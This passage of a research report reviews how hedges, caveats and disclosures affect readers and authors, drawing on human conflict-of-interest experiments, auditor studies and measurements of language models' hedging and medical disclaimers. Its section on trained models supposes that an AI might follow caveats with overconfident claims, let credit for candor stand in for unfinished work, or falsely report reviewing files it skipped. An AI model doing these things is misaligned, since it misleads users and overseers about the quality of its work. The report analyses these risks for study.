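A hedge can help readers decide what to check only if they understand how uncertain the model is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's estimates of the chance that those answers were correct. The researchers computed confidence from the probabilities a model assigned to possible answers, while participants based their estimates on the model's explanation. The 301 participants saw answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to questions the researchers had selected to cover a wide range of model confidence.

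They measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between how well the reader's confidence and the model's confidence match accuracy. If readers think answers are 90% likely to be right and only 60% are, their confidence is poorly calibrated, even if the model's is close to 60%. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each one's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Someone who gives every answer a 60% chance may be perfectly calibrated on average but unable to tell which answers to check.

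With the models' ordinary explanations, readers overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. In a second experiment, the researchers had the models open their explanations with different degrees of confidence. The team's university, UC Irvine (2025), gives the wordings as "I am not sure the answer is A", "I am somewhat sure the answer is A" and "I am sure the Answer is A". Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed.

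This is good evidence that readers understand graded hedges. The medical experiment could not show this because its hedges were random. But the participants only estimated probabilities, so the result is evidence about skepticism, not about whether they would have checked the doubtful answers. If a model writes "I am not sure" and then adds four fluent paragraphs, the length of the answer may also weaken the hedge.

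A statement of doubt can't be more informative than the confidence behind it, however well it is worded. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews how well models' confidence separates right from wrong answers, using a measure called AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On realistic factual questions, results cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, which means the wrong answer would get the higher score in 15 to 30 of every 100 such pairs. These results don't show whether models' written hedges track their accuracy even this well.

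### Hedged answers in real conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations. These exchanges show ordinary use, whereas people in an experiment know they are there to judge answers. In about three quarters of the exchanges, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model classified these replies as checking (such as "Are you sure?"), challenging (offering a correction) or accepting (simply carrying on). Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the time.

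Users checked or challenged an answer slightly more often when it expressed uncertainty. Relative to accepting the answer, checking it was 1.10 times as likely when it expressed uncertainty as when it did not (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.14), and challenging it was 1.04 times as likely (1.01 to 1.07). For example, if 100 users check for every 300 who accept an unhedged answer, about 110 would check for every 300 who accept a hedged one. The ratios were higher for answers that suggested the user verify something, at 1.23 for checking and 1.24 for challenging.

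Users challenge hedged answers slightly more often, but the pattern depends on the task. In conversations about technical help, users were more likely to check after a hedged answer (1.08) and less likely to challenge it (0.86). A plausible reason is that someone fixing a computer responds to "this may be a driver problem" by asking another question, but corrects a flat statement that turns out to be wrong.

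None of this shows that hedges cause scrutiny. Models may hedge more on hard or disputed questions, where users would question the answers anyway. Biswas and Lin adjusted for the topic, the length of the answer, the model and the position in the conversation, but not for how hard the question was. They also detected uncertainty by matching phrases, so a well-placed hedge and an empty one counted the same.

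The transcripts also miss most of what this report calls verification, such as clicks on sources and searches in another window. A user who reads "I'm not sure about the dose", phones a pharmacist and returns with a new question counts as accepting. A user who reads the same answer and closes the window isn't in the data, which include only exchanges where the user replied. Asking "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even though it only sends the question back to the model that wrote the answer. The transcripts therefore can't show whether a hedge led to a useful check or whether the user's challenge was right.

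Among the exchanges with a checkable claim, 31.9% of answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. Even allowing for false matches in the first figure, a reader who doubted the claim would usually have had to find the source alone.

### Whether unflagged claims look safer

A specific caveat could reduce scrutiny of claims that don't carry one, such as the 86 unhedged answers in the opening example, because readers may take the absence of a flag as a sign that somebody has checked. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this the implied truth effect in a paper of that title about warnings on false news headlines. In one of their experiments, people who saw no warnings considered sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When some of the false headlines carried warnings, people considered sharing 16.1% of those with a warning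 and 36.2% of those without one. Marking some of the true headlines as verified removed the effect, presumably because a headline with no label no longer seemed to have been checked.

Readers can easily make the same inference about an AI's work report. A reader who sees timing errors on a list of limitations tests for those and assumes the rest is sound. That is a sensible use of time if the list is thorough, but the agent may have included timing errors only because such lists usually do, without having searched for problems.

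Some AI users describe this reaction. Six of the 18 participants in the study by Mei and colleagues worried that the flags fragmented their reading or narrowed it too much. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another spent extra effort checking whether the system had missed something. Mei and colleagues counted how many checks people wasted on sound statements but did not report how many errors they missed in unmarked text, so the study can't show which reaction was more common. A user interviewed by Warren and colleagues took a high-confidence label to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

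The medical experiment allows a rough test, although Kim and colleagues did not report one. If hedging half of the answers made the others look safer, people should have accepted more of the wrong answers that had no hedge. On questions the AI got wrong, people who never saw a hedge gave correct final answers 33.0% of the time. When the AI's wrong answer was unhedged, the rate was 32.8% in the group that saw impersonal hedges on other answers and 43.6% in the group that saw first-person hedges. There is no sign of implied truth here, and the first-person hedges may even have made people suspicious of the unhedged answers too.

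The comparison is loose because the figures come from separate statistical models with wide margins of error. On questions the AI got right, people in both hedged groups were somewhat more accurate with unhedged answers than people in the plain group, which would fit a small implied truth effect. A system that expresses doubt about every second answer may also look unreliable throughout. A single hedge on page three of a long report could have a very different effect on the other pages.

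### Whether candor makes the source more credible

A caveat could also reduce scrutiny by making its author look honest. Persuasion researchers have studied this with two-sided messages, which include points against their own case. In a 1999 meta-analysis, *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages*, O'Keefe found that messages that raised objections and answered them were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that left the objections unanswered were generally less persuasive. In advertising, however, admitting a drawback made the message more credible without making it less persuasive.

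This distinction matters for AI reports. An agent that writes "I did not run the code, so timing errors are possible" raises an objection and leaves it open, which should make readers more cautious if O'Keefe's general result holds. Writing "I did not run the code, but I traced every shared variable by hand" also answers the objection and would probably be more reassuring, though the reassurance is deserved only if the agent did trace the variables.

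Scientists' disclosures of limitations are closer to the AI case than advertisements are. In *Scientific Uncertainty in News Coverage of Cancer Research*, Jensen (2008) had people read news articles that either reported a study's limitations or left them out. Readers found the scientists and journalists more trustworthy when an article included the limitations and attributed them to the scientists who had done the research. An AI agent that lists the weaknesses of its own work resembles those scientists, so it might gain trust in the same way. However, people who trust an author more may not check the work less, and the experiment did not measure whether readers would have checked the findings.

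Hedges by AI systems seem to have the opposite effect, if any. In the medical experiment, hedges did not significantly change how able, honest or well-meaning people considered the system, but first-person hedges lowered their willingness to use it from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. A few participants saw the hedges as a tactic to seem thoughtful or avoid blame. The main sign of a gain in credibility is still Henestrosa's third experiment, which concerned AI's general limitations.

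Neither mechanism appears to have been tested directly on the limitation lists that AI systems attach to their own work. In a fairly simple test, researchers could plant errors in an AI-written report and give some readers the report alone, some the report with a list that covers every planted error, and some the report with a list that covers only half. If a partial list makes the unlisted parts look safer, readers who get it should catch fewer of the unlisted errors than readers with no list. To test whether candor itself builds trust, researchers could add a group whose list names real but harmless limitations that point to no part of the report. If those readers also check less than readers with no list, the list has made them trust its author.

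## Whether disclosing a problem lowers the discloser's own standards

A caveat can also affect the work before any reader sees it. In the 40-file review, an agent that can add a note about further review may stop reading sooner than one that can't. In the earlier model, even a small rise in the defect rate canceled the benefit of extra checking.

Most of the evidence on people comes from conflicts of interest, such as when a doctor prescribes a drug and also earns consulting fees from its maker. Regulators often require doctors to disclose such fees. Disclosing a payment is different from admitting a flaw in one's work, but in both cases people may take less care to be fair or thorough once they have warned the other side.

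### The coin-jar experiment

The main experiment is by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain gives the full method and figures in a doctoral thesis with the same title. The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and made each one an adviser or an estimator. Over six rounds, estimators guessed the value of jars of coins, seeing each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers examined each jar closely and, unlike the estimators, knew that it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote a suggested value on a form, and the experimenter shuffled the forms and gave one to each estimator.

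Estimators could earn up to $5 for a close guess. In one condition, advisers earned money on the same scale, so both sides wanted an accurate estimate, and this was stated on the form. In the other two conditions, advisers earned more the further the estimate rose above the true value, up to $5.50 for an estimate more than $5 too high. Estimators in one of these conditions did not know about this incentive. In the other, they could read in large bold type under the suggestion that the adviser was "paid based on how high the estimator is".

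After giving their advice, all advisers privately wrote down what they thought the jar was worth, with a bonus for accuracy. The difference between their advice and this private estimate shows how much they inflated the advice.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
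| Advice minus private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's final estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between advice and final estimate | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers inflated their advice more than twice as much with disclosure as without it (p < 0.05). The advice rose by $4.00, but the gap between the advice and the final estimate, which measures how much estimators discounted the advice, grew by only $2.47, and that increase could be chance (p = 0.11). Estimators made significantly larger errors. They earned less and advisers earned more, though neither difference in pay was quite significant (p = 0.052 and 0.07).

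The experiment is better evidence about advisers than about the harm to estimators. Advisers without a conflict undervalued the jars by about $2.50 on average, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth by accident. An estimator who sensibly discounted that advice could end up further from the true value. With disclosure, the average estimate of $18.14 almost matched the average true value of $18.16, but only because guesses that were too high and too low canceled out. These problems don't affect the comparison between an adviser's public and private figures.

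One reason estimators discount too little is anchoring, people's tendency to keep their judgments close to a number they have just seen. Cain describes another experiment, in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down, and others read vaguer boilerplate saying it might have. The figures strongly affected the answers, but the disclosures had no significant effect.

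### Strategic exaggeration and moral licensing

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes two reasons why advisers might give worse advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. In strategic exaggeration, the adviser expects the client to discount the advice and inflates it to compensate. In moral licensing, disclosure weakens the adviser's motivation to behave professionally. The adviser may feel entitled to act partly in their own interest after disclosing, or may reason that a client who knows about the conflict should expect bias.

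Strategic exaggeration can follow from the payments alone. Suppose an estimator's final estimate is a weighted average of the advice *A* and the estimator's own guess *g*, with weight *w* on the advice. To get the estimate up to a target *T*, the adviser has to suggest

*A* = (*T* − (1 − *w*)*g*) / *w*

An adviser can give higher advice after a disclosure with the same goal and the same scruples. Suppose, for illustration, that a jar is worth $18, the estimator's own guess is $14, and the adviser earns the most once the estimate passes $23. If the adviser expects the estimator to put a weight of 0.9 on the advice, the adviser has to say $24 to bring the estimate to $23. If a disclosure lowers the expected weight to 0.6, the adviser has to say $29.

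Loewenstein and colleagues point out a difficulty with this explanation. An adviser with no self-restraint should already have exaggerated as much as was profitable before any disclosure. The cap on payments partly resolves this, since an adviser gains nothing by going past the target. But the advisers in the coin-jar experiment seem to have held back. Without disclosure, their advice was only $3.32 above their private estimates, so even an estimator who accepted it in full would usually have fallen short of the $5 overestimate that paid best. With disclosure, they exceeded that margin by about $2. They may have expected estimators to discount their advice and compensated for it, or they may have felt less need for restraint.

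Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested each explanation separately. Loewenstein and colleagues report that, in the test of strategic exaggeration, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased. A smaller group made it less biased because they expected a client who knew about the conflict to dismiss anything that looked exaggerated. The same incentive can therefore make advice more or less biased, depending on how the adviser expects the client to react.

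To test for moral licensing, researchers asked people to judge an adviser who gave biased advice with the intention of misleading someone. People considered this less unethical if a disclosure came first. Loewenstein and colleagues call this strong evidence for moral licensing, but it doesn't show that this attitude caused the extra inflation in the coin-jar experiment. Someone can think a disclosure makes misleading advice more forgivable without giving more of it after disclosing.

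In the main 2011 experiment, advisers suggested values to estimators for four real houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. According to Cain's thesis, 261 people took part. Each adviser kept the same estimator throughout and had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers without a conflict of interest suggested about $204,000 on average, whether or not they disclosed how they were paid. Those with a conflict suggested an average of $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. So having to disclose inflated the advice only when the adviser had something to gain.

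Estimators again earned less when their advisers disclosed a conflict. Sah later repeated Cain and colleagues' house-price experiment and again found that advisers gave more biased advice when they disclosed their conflict. As in the original, there was little or no sign that disclosure made estimators discount the advice more.

The last of the 2011 experiments tested a way to get people to discount advice from someone with a conflict of interest. People took such advice almost at face value when it was the only advice they had, whether or not the conflict was disclosed, but gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, this worked only if both pieces of advice arrived together, both sources' interests were disclosed, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased.

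### Sanctions and professional norms

Advisers in these experiments risked little by exaggerating, since estimators could not punish them. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) added a way to punish advisers. An investor received some money and chose how much to put into a risky asset. The investment doubled if the investor estimated an unknown value accurately and halved otherwise. An adviser with better information suggested a value and earned more the higher the investor's estimate was, but only if the investor put money in. In some conditions, the investor could also pay to have an adviser penalized for bad advice, but gained no money by doing so.

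Disclosure alone did not make the advice more biased, possibly because a suspicious investor could refuse to invest, but it did not reduce the bias enough either. When investors could also impose penalties, disclosure made the advice much less biased and the investors' judgments more accurate. Church and Kuang had expected disclosure and penalties to work together, because an investor who doesn't know about a conflict of interest has little reason to pay for a penalty.

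*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that the effect of disclosure depended on what advisers believed was normal conduct. When ordinary participants played advisers, disclosure tended to make financial advice more biased and medical advice less biased. Sah explains that disclosure reminds advisers of the norm in their field, and that people expect self-interest in finance but expect medical advisers to put clients first. Among professional financial and medical advisers, whose training often stresses the client's interests, disclosure typically reduced bias.

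Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* also used coin jars but gave advisers a reputation to protect. It concludes that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Cain and Banker (*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, 2020) argue that the experiments favorable to disclosure are unrealistic because the advisers clearly know they are lying. Church and Kuang's advisers knew that any value outside a certain range was wrong, and they were always penalized for reporting one if the investor requested a penalty. In some of Sah's experiments, the medical advisers knew which option was better for the client, while the financial advisers could still claim to believe their advice. Cain and Banker say that once Sah removed this difference, the results showed only that medical norms reduce deliberate lying.

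A doctor with industry ties may sincerely believe that the sponsor's drug is best. Disclosure then has no lie to expose, and it would be hard to know whom to punish. Church and Kuang acknowledge that sanctions would be less effective where advice could also turn out badly through bad luck.

This objection seems right about sanctions, but it also affects the case for moral licensing. As Cain and Banker mention, the 2011 participants who judged the adviser's ethics were judging someone who deliberately gave a number outside the range that contained the true one. The most direct evidence for moral licensing therefore also concerns deliberate deception, and shows less about advisers who are biased without realizing it.

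If an AI agent falsely reports that it read all 40 files, its log can show that it didn't. But almost nothing in the log could disprove a caveat such as "some files may warrant further review". A rule that penalizes false reports would therefore deter the false claim but not the vague caveat. It could even encourage vague caveats, unless it also required the agent to name what it had skipped.

### How well moral licensing replicates

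Psychologists studied moral licensing before anyone applied it to disclosure. In a 2001 experiment, Monin and Miller found that people who had first picked a Black applicant for one job were more likely to recommend a white applicant for another. Later experiments reported similar effects after people bought environmentally friendly products, imagined doing volunteer work or remembered helping someone. A 2015 meta-analysis by Blanken and colleagues put the average effect at 0.31 standard deviations, which is fairly small.

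That estimate now looks too high. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* reanalyzed earlier data with two methods that correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results. One reduced the estimate to 0.18 standard deviations and the other to −0.05, which is effectively zero.

In *Moral Licensing* (2024), Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues tested the literature by repeating randomly chosen experiments from it. They preregistered each replication and used samples 2.5 times as large as the originals. The team included Moore, one of the researchers who did the coin-jar experiment.

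| Result | Original findings | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Moral licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Moral consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No significant effect | 24% | 72% |

Moral consistency, in which one good act makes another more likely, is the opposite of licensing. The replications covered 25 findings, so the 8% is two findings, one of which reached only marginal significance. The clearer case involved people reporting their income dishonestly, which is at least closer to slanted advice than choosing a luxury product is.

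These replications all ran online, which may have affected the results. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for publication bias, they estimated an effect of 0.51 standard deviations when someone was observing the participants and −0.01 when nobody was. They suggest that licensing works mainly through reputation, because people can risk looking a little worse once others have seen them behave well.

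The finding that conflicted advisers exaggerate more after disclosing still stands, since Sah's direct repetition of the house-price experiment succeeded. The failed replications do weaken licensing as an explanation for it. Most licensing experiments, though, test whether a good deed in one matter leads to worse behavior in another, which is a broader question than disclosure. A warning concerns the same advice the adviser is about to slant, so it gives the adviser a more specific excuse ("I told you I was paid for this"). That excuse could work even if buying a green product doesn't make people cheat.

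### Auditors who accept a note instead of a correction

Unlike the conflicted advisers, who slanted a number, auditors decide whether a company must correct a known problem in its accounts. *The Effects of Uncertainty and Disclosure on Auditors' Fair Value Materiality Decisions* (Griffin, 2014) found that auditors were less likely to require a correction to a highly uncertain figure when the client added a disclosure about it. Griffin describes this as consistent with moral licensing.

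In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in Griffin's 2010 thesis, 91 auditors from a large accounting firm read about a manufacturer that had valued some equipment at $3.45 million. The audit firm's specialists arrived at a lower range, and the manufacturer opposed any correction. Griffin varied how subjective the inputs to the valuation were, how wide the specialists' range was, and whether the manufacturer had added a paragraph to the footnotes giving its main assumptions and the range of possible values. The auditors rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, how likely they were to require a correction.

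When the valuation was highly subjective and the range was wide, the average rating was 6.88 without the extra paragraph and 4.34 with it (p = 0.03). The paragraph did not change the recorded value, but it seems to have made the auditors more willing to accept it.

Griffin made that comparison after the planned test had failed, and it involved only 12 auditors without the paragraph and 13 with it. The planned test covered all valuations with a wide range, and disclosure did not significantly reduce the likelihood of a correction (p = 0.24). For the less subjective valuations with a wide range, the rating rose with disclosure, from 3.89 to 5.18. Disclosure also had no clear effect on the size of the correction the auditors would require.

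Moral licensing is one possible explanation, but in the thesis Griffin predicted the result from a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. An auditor may think a rough figure is acceptable if readers can see how rough it is. That could be a reasonable professional judgment, but its value depends on whether investors use the footnote. Griffin cites evidence that they give more weight to the figures in the accounts than to the notes.

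Also, the client wrote the disclosure, while the auditor decided whether to demand a correction. The experiment is therefore about a checker who accepts a disclosure in place of a correction. An example with AI would be a reviewer who sees "timing errors are possible" in an agent's report and approves the code without asking the agent to run it.

In later experiments, the auditors made the disclosures themselves. Since the late 2010s, auditors of listed companies in many countries have had to describe in their own reports the most significant issues they dealt with, called key audit matters. *The effect of key audit matters and management disclosures on auditors' judgements* (Ma, Coram and Troshani, 2023) summarizes a 2019 experiment by Asbahr and Ruhnke. Auditors in that experiment were less willing to require a correction to an estimate when they reported that estimate as a key audit matter,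 which is closer to a person relaxing their own standards after disclosing a problem.

Ma and colleagues expected the opposite, that auditors would pay more attention to an issue disclosed in the notes, because auditing standards tell them to consider disclosures when they decide whether an error is large enough to matter. They gave 50 Australian auditors, 70% of them partners or directors, the version of Griffin's materials with a subjective valuation and a wide range. Some of the auditors worked under rules that required them to report key audit matters and some did not, and the client's footnote was either short or expanded.

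| What the accounts and audit report would include | Felt accountability (1 to 10) | Expected correction |
|---|---|---|
| Short footnote | 9.86 | $128,571 |
| Expanded footnote | 8.45 | $261,538 |
| Short footnote and key audit matters | 8.55 | $202,636 |
| Expanded footnote and key audit matters | 8.08 | $595,833 |

Auditors felt less accountable for the accounts when either disclosure was present, as moral licensing predicts, but they did not become more lenient. The expected correction, which combines how likely auditors were to require a correction with its size, was by far the largest in the group that saw both disclosures. One auditor in that group wrote, "Go for the highest audit write down", and hoped this would make the client revisit its assumptions.

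Neither disclosure significantly affected the likelihood of requiring a correction, the measure Griffin had used. Ma and colleagues suggest that this may be because Australian rules have required the expanded footnote since 2015, after previously only encouraging it. Auditors may give a client less credit for a required disclosure. But each group had only 11 to 14 auditors, so chance could account for much of the difference between the two experiments.

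The timing of the disclosure may also explain why Ma and colleagues did not find what Asbahr and Ruhnke found. Asbahr and Ruhnke's auditors already knew that the estimate would appear as a key audit matter. Ma and colleagues told their auditors only that the rules required such matters to appear, so those auditors considered the correction before deciding what to disclose. If the order matters, an agent that has already written "timing errors are possible" may be less inclined to run the code than one that decides whether to run it before writing the caveat. Neither experiment varied the order on its own, so this is a guess.

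### What could carry over to a trained model

Strategic exaggeration could carry over to an AI model fairly easily because it doesn't depend on guilt or pride. It requires only that the model does better when people accept its output, and that people discount output with a caveat. Training could create both conditions if it rewards persuasive answers and marks down hedged ones. A model might then learn to follow each caveat with a stronger claim, such as "I did not run the code, but the fix is definitely correct". It would not need to reason about the reader's discount, since training could favor such sentences because they score well. As with the human advisers, the incentive could also lead to restraint if graders punish the exaggeration they detect.

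Moral licensing is harder to apply to language models. The usual account assumes that people want to see themselves as good, and that doing something good makes them feel freer to behave worse. Whether a language model has such a self-image is an open question, and evidence from people can't settle it. A model could still imitate the behavior, because its training text contains many examples of people excusing poor work by pointing to a warning they gave.

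The findings of Rotella and colleagues suggest that licensing in people depends mostly on credit from observers. If so, a model may show something similar even without a self-image. If a grader gives points for candor, those points could offset the ones lost on unfinished work, which would weaken the model's incentive to finish it.

Griffin's result might transfer most directly to an AI reviewer that checks another agent's work. The reviewer would only have to treat a fault as less serious when the agent discloses it, and its instructions or training could easily lead it to do so.

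The limited direct evidence on AI agents does not show that disclosing problems lowers their standards. Gomez's coding agents finished no less work when they had a channel for reporting problems. But they also had a written policy against cheating, which may have kept their standards up, much as the "clients first" norm seems to have done for Sah's professional advisers.

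## How language models word their caveats

Whatever a caveat does to the effort behind an answer, it still has to give the reader useful information about that answer. Three tests help to judge whether it does:

- Does it track the chance of error? A model should hedge more often on claims that turn out to be wrong.
- Does it name the specific weakness, as a note about an unopened folder would?
- Does it name the weakness that matters most?

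A caveat can be true and specific but omit a more important limitation. Suppose the agent in the 40-file review skipped the billing folder but reports only that three files have confusing variable names. A user who fixed the names would still release payment code that nobody had read.

### Measuring whether hedges track confidence

Researchers often test a model's hedges against its own confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) examined whether models use each hedge consistently, even if they use it differently from people. If a model writes "perhaps" only when it is almost certain, new readers will misread the word, but readers who know how the model uses it can still learn something about the model's confidence.

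Thirteen models answered questions from 11 datasets, using at most one hedge per sentence. Each model then gave further answers to the same questions, and a language model judged which of these contradicted the original. The confidence in a sentence is the share of further answers that don't contradict it. A hedge's score is the average confidence of the sentences that contain it.

In an example with invented numbers, a model writes "I think the bridge opened in 1932", and three of ten further answers give a different year, so its confidence in the sentence is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. "I think" also appears in two other sentences, in which the model's confidence is 0.9 and 0.5. The score for "I think" is the average, (0.7 + 0.9 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.7.

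The mismatch is the difference between this score and the model's confidence when it uses the hedge again. Suppose the score for "I think" is 0.7. If the model next uses the phrase at confidence levels of 0.6 and 0.9, the score is off by 0.1 and 0.2, or 0.15 on average. If it then uses the phrase on harder questions at confidence levels of 0.3 and 0.5, the score is off by 0.3 on average. A reader who had learned what "I think" means from the easier questions would trust the harder answers too much.

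The real models showed this pattern. On new questions from the same dataset, the average miss ranged from 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On questions from a different dataset, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.29. For OpenAI's GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

Different hedges also tended to have similar scores. Liu and Cohan measured this with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean), which ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. Four hedges with scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would give about 0.15. Liu and Cohan conclude that models struggle to distinguish between hedges, which seems fairer for the models at the bottom of that range than for those at the top. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest variation and also the smallest misses. Its small misses may be less impressive than they sound, because if every hedge goes with about the same confidence,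 the scores will rarely be far off.

Whether a sentence has a hedge at all seems to be a fairly stable signal across datasets, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" often isn't, so readers shouldn't read much into the exact word. When the ranking included "no hedge" as an option, most models' hedges seemed to fall in a similar order from one dataset to the next. For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation was 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. Leaving out "no hedge" lowered the correlation to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it held steady for one small model.

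Prompting did not fix this. Liu and Cohan told four of the models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty. This instruction had made hedges match human readings better in earlier work, but here the scores of different hedges moved closer together in all four models.

Confidence in this sense also differs from the chance of being right. A model that gives the same wrong year eleven times has a confidence of 1, even though that answer most needs a caveat. The study found that, for most models, the same hedge went with lower confidence on datasets where the model made more mistakes, with correlations of 0.6 or more for eight of the 13. Readers should therefore trust "probably" less on hard questions, but they usually can't tell which questions are hard for the model.

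### Putting a known probability into words

A model might hedge badly because it can't judge its own confidence or because it can't put a probability into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested only the second ability, by giving nine models the numbers to describe. Each model saw 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood or a severe drug reaction, presented as another forecasting system's output. It then chose one of seven terms for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. If all the estimates are close to 5%, for example, the event is unlikely and the forecast is fairly certain.

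The researchers scored the choices from 0 to 1 by whether stronger words went with higher numbers, and took points off for terms a model never used. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood. Its words were also close to the probability ranges experts attach to them, with an average error of 0.08. It scored only 0.37 on certainty, and no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", however widely the estimates varied. Giving them the exact summary figures did not help, so the arithmetic was probably not the difficulty.

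The design may account for some of the low scores, because the estimates never varied much. For an event with roughly even odds, their standard deviation ranged from less than 2 percentage points to about 7. A model could reasonably call all of those forecasts "somewhat certain", but it then lost points for never using "completely uncertain". GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the researchers scored its choices against the variance of the estimates instead. But scores fell further when the researchers removed the two middle terms, and no model then exceeded 0.24.

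The likelihood result suggests that a strong model can have the words for different degrees of certainty and still not use them well for its own claims. This inference combines evidence from different systems, because Liu and Cohan did not test GPT-5.4. If graders mark hedged answers down, a model may also leave out doubts it could express.

### How often models add medical disclaimers

The usual medical disclaimer, "I am an AI, not a doctor", works much like a general warning. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models released between 2022 and 2025 included such a disclaimer. The test items were 500 health questions based on common internet searches, 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 photographs of skin conditions. Every model received each item three times in early 2025.

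| Release year of the models | Health questions: answers with a disclaimer | Medical images: answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | not tested |
| 2023 | 12.4% | 19.6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | no overall figure |
| 2025 | 0.97% | 1.05% |

The decline is less smooth than these averages suggest. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the 2024 models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash added disclaimers to 57.2% of its answers to health questions, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 2.5%. GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, both from 2025, never added one.

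The 2025 figure for images also looks wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 26.9% of its answers on mammograms, 68.8% on chest X-rays and 26.0% on skin photographs. A simple average over the four 2025 models and the three kinds of image is therefore about 10%, not the published 1.05%. The same calculation for 2023 gives about 20%, close to the published number. The share of image answers with disclaimers therefore probably fell by about half.

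Sharma and colleagues counted only statements about the model's own limits, so "I suggest you consult your physician" did not qualify. The definition greatly affects the count. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, collected 908 answers from four models to real patients' questions in July 2025. They counted both disclaimers and advice to see a professional, and found one or the other in 99% of answers. Grok 3, which had no disclaimers in the earlier count, told patients to see a professional, either unconditionally or urgently, in 89% of its answers.

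Newer models show the same split. In November 2025, Zhang, Chen and colleagues put 25 questions about low back pain to ten models, including ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 3 Pro (*Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, 2026). The most recent study, *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), covers 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models and reports disclaimers and referrals separately.

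| Source | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 models | Statement that the model is not a doctor or not qualified | 0.97% |
| *Curbside Chatbots* | Statement that the model is not qualified | 11% |
| *Curbside Chatbots* | Advice to consult a professional | 85% |
| Zhang and colleagues, text questions | Either | 82.8% |
| Reis and colleagues | Either | 99% |

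The 11% in *Curbside Chatbots* doesn't show that disclaimers have returned since 2025, because Sharma and colleagues also found them more often in answers about mental health than in most other areas. The 41 models in *Curbside Chatbots* differed widely, with no clear pattern by company or generation, and 21 of them included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of answers. The newest data therefore don't clearly show a steady decline from one generation to the next.

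Measurements of how often models add disclaimers to answers about images conflict, even when the definitions are similar. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, versions of GPT-4o from late 2024 added disclaimers to at most a few percent of answers. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, a study of children's hip X-rays, GPT-4o added them to 96.9% of answers. A typical disclaimer was that "your child's medical team" must review the image. Perhaps questions about a child prompt more caution than questions like "What does my chest X-ray mean?", but the model version or how the researchers accessed it could also explain the gap.

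### Whether the lost disclaimers were useful

Most of the disclaimers that disappeared from answers to health questions probably gave readers little information. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health, 13.7% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about medication safety. The low rate for medication safety is not evidence that its advice on drug interactions was the most reliable. Its use of disclaimers seems to have depended more on the topic of the question than on the risk of a bad answer.

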